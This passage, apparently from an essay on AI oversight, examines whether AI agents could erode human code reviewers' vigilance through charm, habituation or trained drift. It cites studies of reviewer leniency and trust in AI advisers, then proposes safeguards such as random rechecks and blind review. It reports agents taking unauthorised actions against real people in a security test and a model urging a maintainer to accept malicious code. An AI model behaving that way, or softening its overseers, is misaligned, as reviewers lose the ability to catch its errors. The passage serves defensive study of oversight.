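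Shifts over months look similar but smaller. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. The typical size of the code changes stayed the same, and approval of code written by people fell over the period. Reviewers also took much longer to respond, which Yu takes as a sign that they were overloaded and approving out of habit.

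Volume may well be the main cause of lax review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about code review, one programmer complains that "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, people formally reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes with no trace of AI, but less than 30 per cent of changes from accounts that used automation to submit them in bulk. AI-written changes in general also had lower review rates, but that gap disappeared once contributors were weighted appropriately. Reviewers therefore seem to have neglected the accounts that sent them the most work, which does not suggest that AI had won leniency through favours.

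### Relying on an adviser that is wrong

An overseer who has relaxed needs to notice if the system gets worse. There seems to be no published study of people relying on an assistant that slowly deteriorates, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues come close. Students discussed five questions with an AI adviser. For some students, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, for others in half of them, and for the rest in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table shows the share of students the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation.

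| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. The students had little confidence in their fifth answers, so they were easy to sway. But a third experiment, in which the adviser argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in, gave a similar result. Among students who received feedback, 67 per cent gave way to an adviser that had been right four times, and 21 per cent to one that had been wrong four times. Among those without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

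The students mostly trusted the adviser from the start and lost that trust only when they learned it was wrong. An AI may therefore have little need to build up an overseer's goodwill if nobody checks its answers. The 67 per cent figure also shows the risk of trust based on a good record, which left these students more exposed to the adviser's first falsehood. All five conversations took place in one session, however, and an experienced reviewer may notice errors that a student would miss.

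### Judgement that shifts unnoticed

Overseers have the most freedom when more than one answer is defensible, and a shift in their judgement is hardest to see in those cases. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to assess an advisory service for farmers with the help of an AI agent. The analysts made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommended whether to expand the service or end it. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case it could for its assigned option.

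They chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of about 200 choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

None of these analysts did anything wrong, since both options were defensible. The help was also valuable. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The trial involved no favours, and the analysts were using the agent rather than overseeing it. But it strongly supports the fourth premise, because someone who examined one analyst's report would have found nothing odd in it. Only the pattern across many choices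 revealed the agent's influence.

### Cultivation, drift and earned trust

The fifth premise covers two different possibilities, and a third can look just like them from outside.

One is deliberate cultivation, which nobody appears to have shown in a deployed model. The closest real case occurred during a cyber security test in July 2026. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) adds that a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer decides what enters a project, so this was an attempt to win over an overseer. But it happened within a test, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, rather than over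 months of working together.

Simulations offer further hints. Anthropic tested models from six developers and describes cases in which a model pursued its own motives against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human co-worker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude raised concerns with a simulated version of the company's chief executive, who rejected them. Claude then coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. These models tried to influence people through advice and argument rather than favours.

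Drift can happen without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose that raters who see two equally sound answers pick the more pleasant one 60 per cent of the time. Training will then make pleasant answers more common. If a company also trains its agent on reviewers' approvals, the agent will learn whatever gets its work approved, which includes writing better code but also anything that makes reviewers less careful.

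Some evidence suggests that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. Citing an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, reports that users most approved of the conversations that were quietly disempowering them. Anthropic's own summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, stresses that the AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study concerned users with personal problems and decisions, so it does not show that any system has learned to win leniency from its reviewers.

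When a system earns trust by doing good work, the overseer sensibly checks less of that work. The principal gains, because her time is worth more elsewhere. A test for leniency must not flag this kind of reduced checking.

### Does her leniency follow reliability or pleasantness?

Suppose the agent makes 100 changes a month. The reviewer reads 80 of them closely in January but only 40 in June, and she catches every serious error in what she reads. In January, 8 of the 100 changes contain a serious error, so she lets through 1.6 on average.

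- If the agent has improved and only 2 changes in June contain an error, she lets through 1.2. She does half the reading and the company is still slightly safer.
- If 8 changes still contain an error, she lets through 4.8, three times as many as in January.

She cannot tell from her own impressions which has happened. Even if the agent has not improved, she finds 6.4 errors in January and 3.2 in June because she reads half as much. She may conclude that the agent is getting better and read still less, so her leniency could grow steadily without any favours. To prevent this, a colleague has to recheck a random sample of all the changes, including those the reviewer never opened.

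If the colleague finds that the error rate is still 8 per cent, the reviewer's leniency is unearned, but the agent's charm may not be the cause. The company can find out what is by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the reviewer reads more.

| Explanation for her lighter checking | Same work, blunter manner | News of an error she missed | Half the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts its record | Little change | Reads more | Little change |
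| She likes the agent | Reads more | Little change | Little change |
| She is overloaded | Little change | Brief rise at most | Reads more |

If she reads more only when the agent stops being agreeable, its pleasantness was making her lenient. Several explanations may apply at once, and one reviewer's habits vary from month to month, so a company would get clearer answers by randomly assigning these changes across a large team. Yu's data cannot settle the question for the 400 open-source reviewers, because they include neither an independent error rate nor a measure of how agreeable the agents were.

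### How an AI differs from a human giver

A plant manager can remember every ham he has given and mention one at the right moment. Many AI systems retain little or nothing from one session to the next. This makes it harder for them to cultivate a reviewer deliberately, which requires keeping track of whom they have helped and what to ask for next. Products that store memories between sessions reduce that difficulty. Forgetting doesn't prevent drift, because a trained habit of pleasing people needs no memory and the reviewer will still remember how helpful the system was.

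Logging also makes it harder for an AI to win leniency this way. Investigators had to reconstruct the Lake Charles inspectors' lunches from emails and interviews, but a company can record every word its agent writes to a reviewer. The logs help only if someone reads them for patterns, since each entry may look harmless. They can also be less complete than they seem. Anthropic notes that it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a single session when customers build their own agents on its models.

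One model may deal with thousands of overseers, so a slight tendency to soften them would affect all of them at once, and a replacement reviewer may already be used to the same model from her last job. But having so many reviews also makes a slight tendency detectable. Suppose a pleasant manner raises the approval rate from 30 to 31 per cent. A company would need about 33,000 reviews with the pleasant manner and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A reviewer who handles 100 changes a month would take 55 years to supply them, but 1,000 such reviewers would take less than a month.

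An AI agent normally has no money or villa to offer. This largely rules out sudden corruption by bribery and leaves small accommodations as the main thing it can give. The agent also cannot be imprisoned, so the law that deters a human briber does not deter it directly, although its developer may retrain or withdraw it. But the lack of legal risk also weakens the bond between agent and overseer. A reviewer who let an agent draft her report has done nothing shameful, so the favour does not expose her to blackmail or reveal whether she is corruptible.

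Taken together, these differences make cultivation harder for an AI than for a plant manager, but they offer much less protection against drift.

### Safeguards for each premise

A company can weaken the first premise by having the reviewer get help from a system she doesn't review. If one system writes the code she checks, a different one, preferably from another developer, can draft her reports. This is just as convenient for her, and the system under review has less to offer her.

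The second premise is a reason to make reviews blind to the system's manner. The reviewer would see the code, the test results and a plain description in a standard format, without compliments or chat. The description would have to include the reasons behind the code, which the programmers in *3100 Opinions* complain are often missing from AI-written code. But conversation can help people recognise the truth. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback accepted true answers far more often than false ones in the first four conversations (81 against 48 per cent). Students showed no such preference when the adviser gave only a bare answer. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers ask questions about the code but have another tool rewrite the replies in a neutral style.

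Rotating overseers interrupts any build-up of leniency, as it does among human officials, and a new overseer has not yet grown used to the agent's work. Rotation helps less if she has spent years working with another copy of the same model. Rotating overseers between types of work may be better, because it also breaks the monotony that seems to wear down attention.

Cumulative records address the third premise more directly. A company can track how much each reviewer approves, comments and rejects over months, and compare this with the error rate from random rechecks. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes a program that looks for habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the same program using standard measures of language, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its alarms are correct with how many real cases it catches. That is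 good enough to justify talking to a reviewer, but not disciplining her. The company should also promptly tell reviewers about errors they passed, since the students in the advice experiments adjusted their trust only when they learned the right answers.

For the fourth premise, a reviewer can write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's. IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the analysts' trial similarly proposed that an agent should ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both sides. A reviewer may still change her mind, since analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. But a supervisor could at least see the switch in the written record, and could look for reviewers who nearly always switch in the agent's favour.

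The fifth premise is mainly the developer's responsibility. The developer can train systems on whether their work later proved sound, giving less weight to whether a reviewer liked it at the time. It can also compare how a model treats people who approve its work with how it treats people who have no say over it. A model that does favours only for its reviewers needs much closer scrutiny than one that is equally obliging to both groups, though the latter may still have drifted towards flattery.
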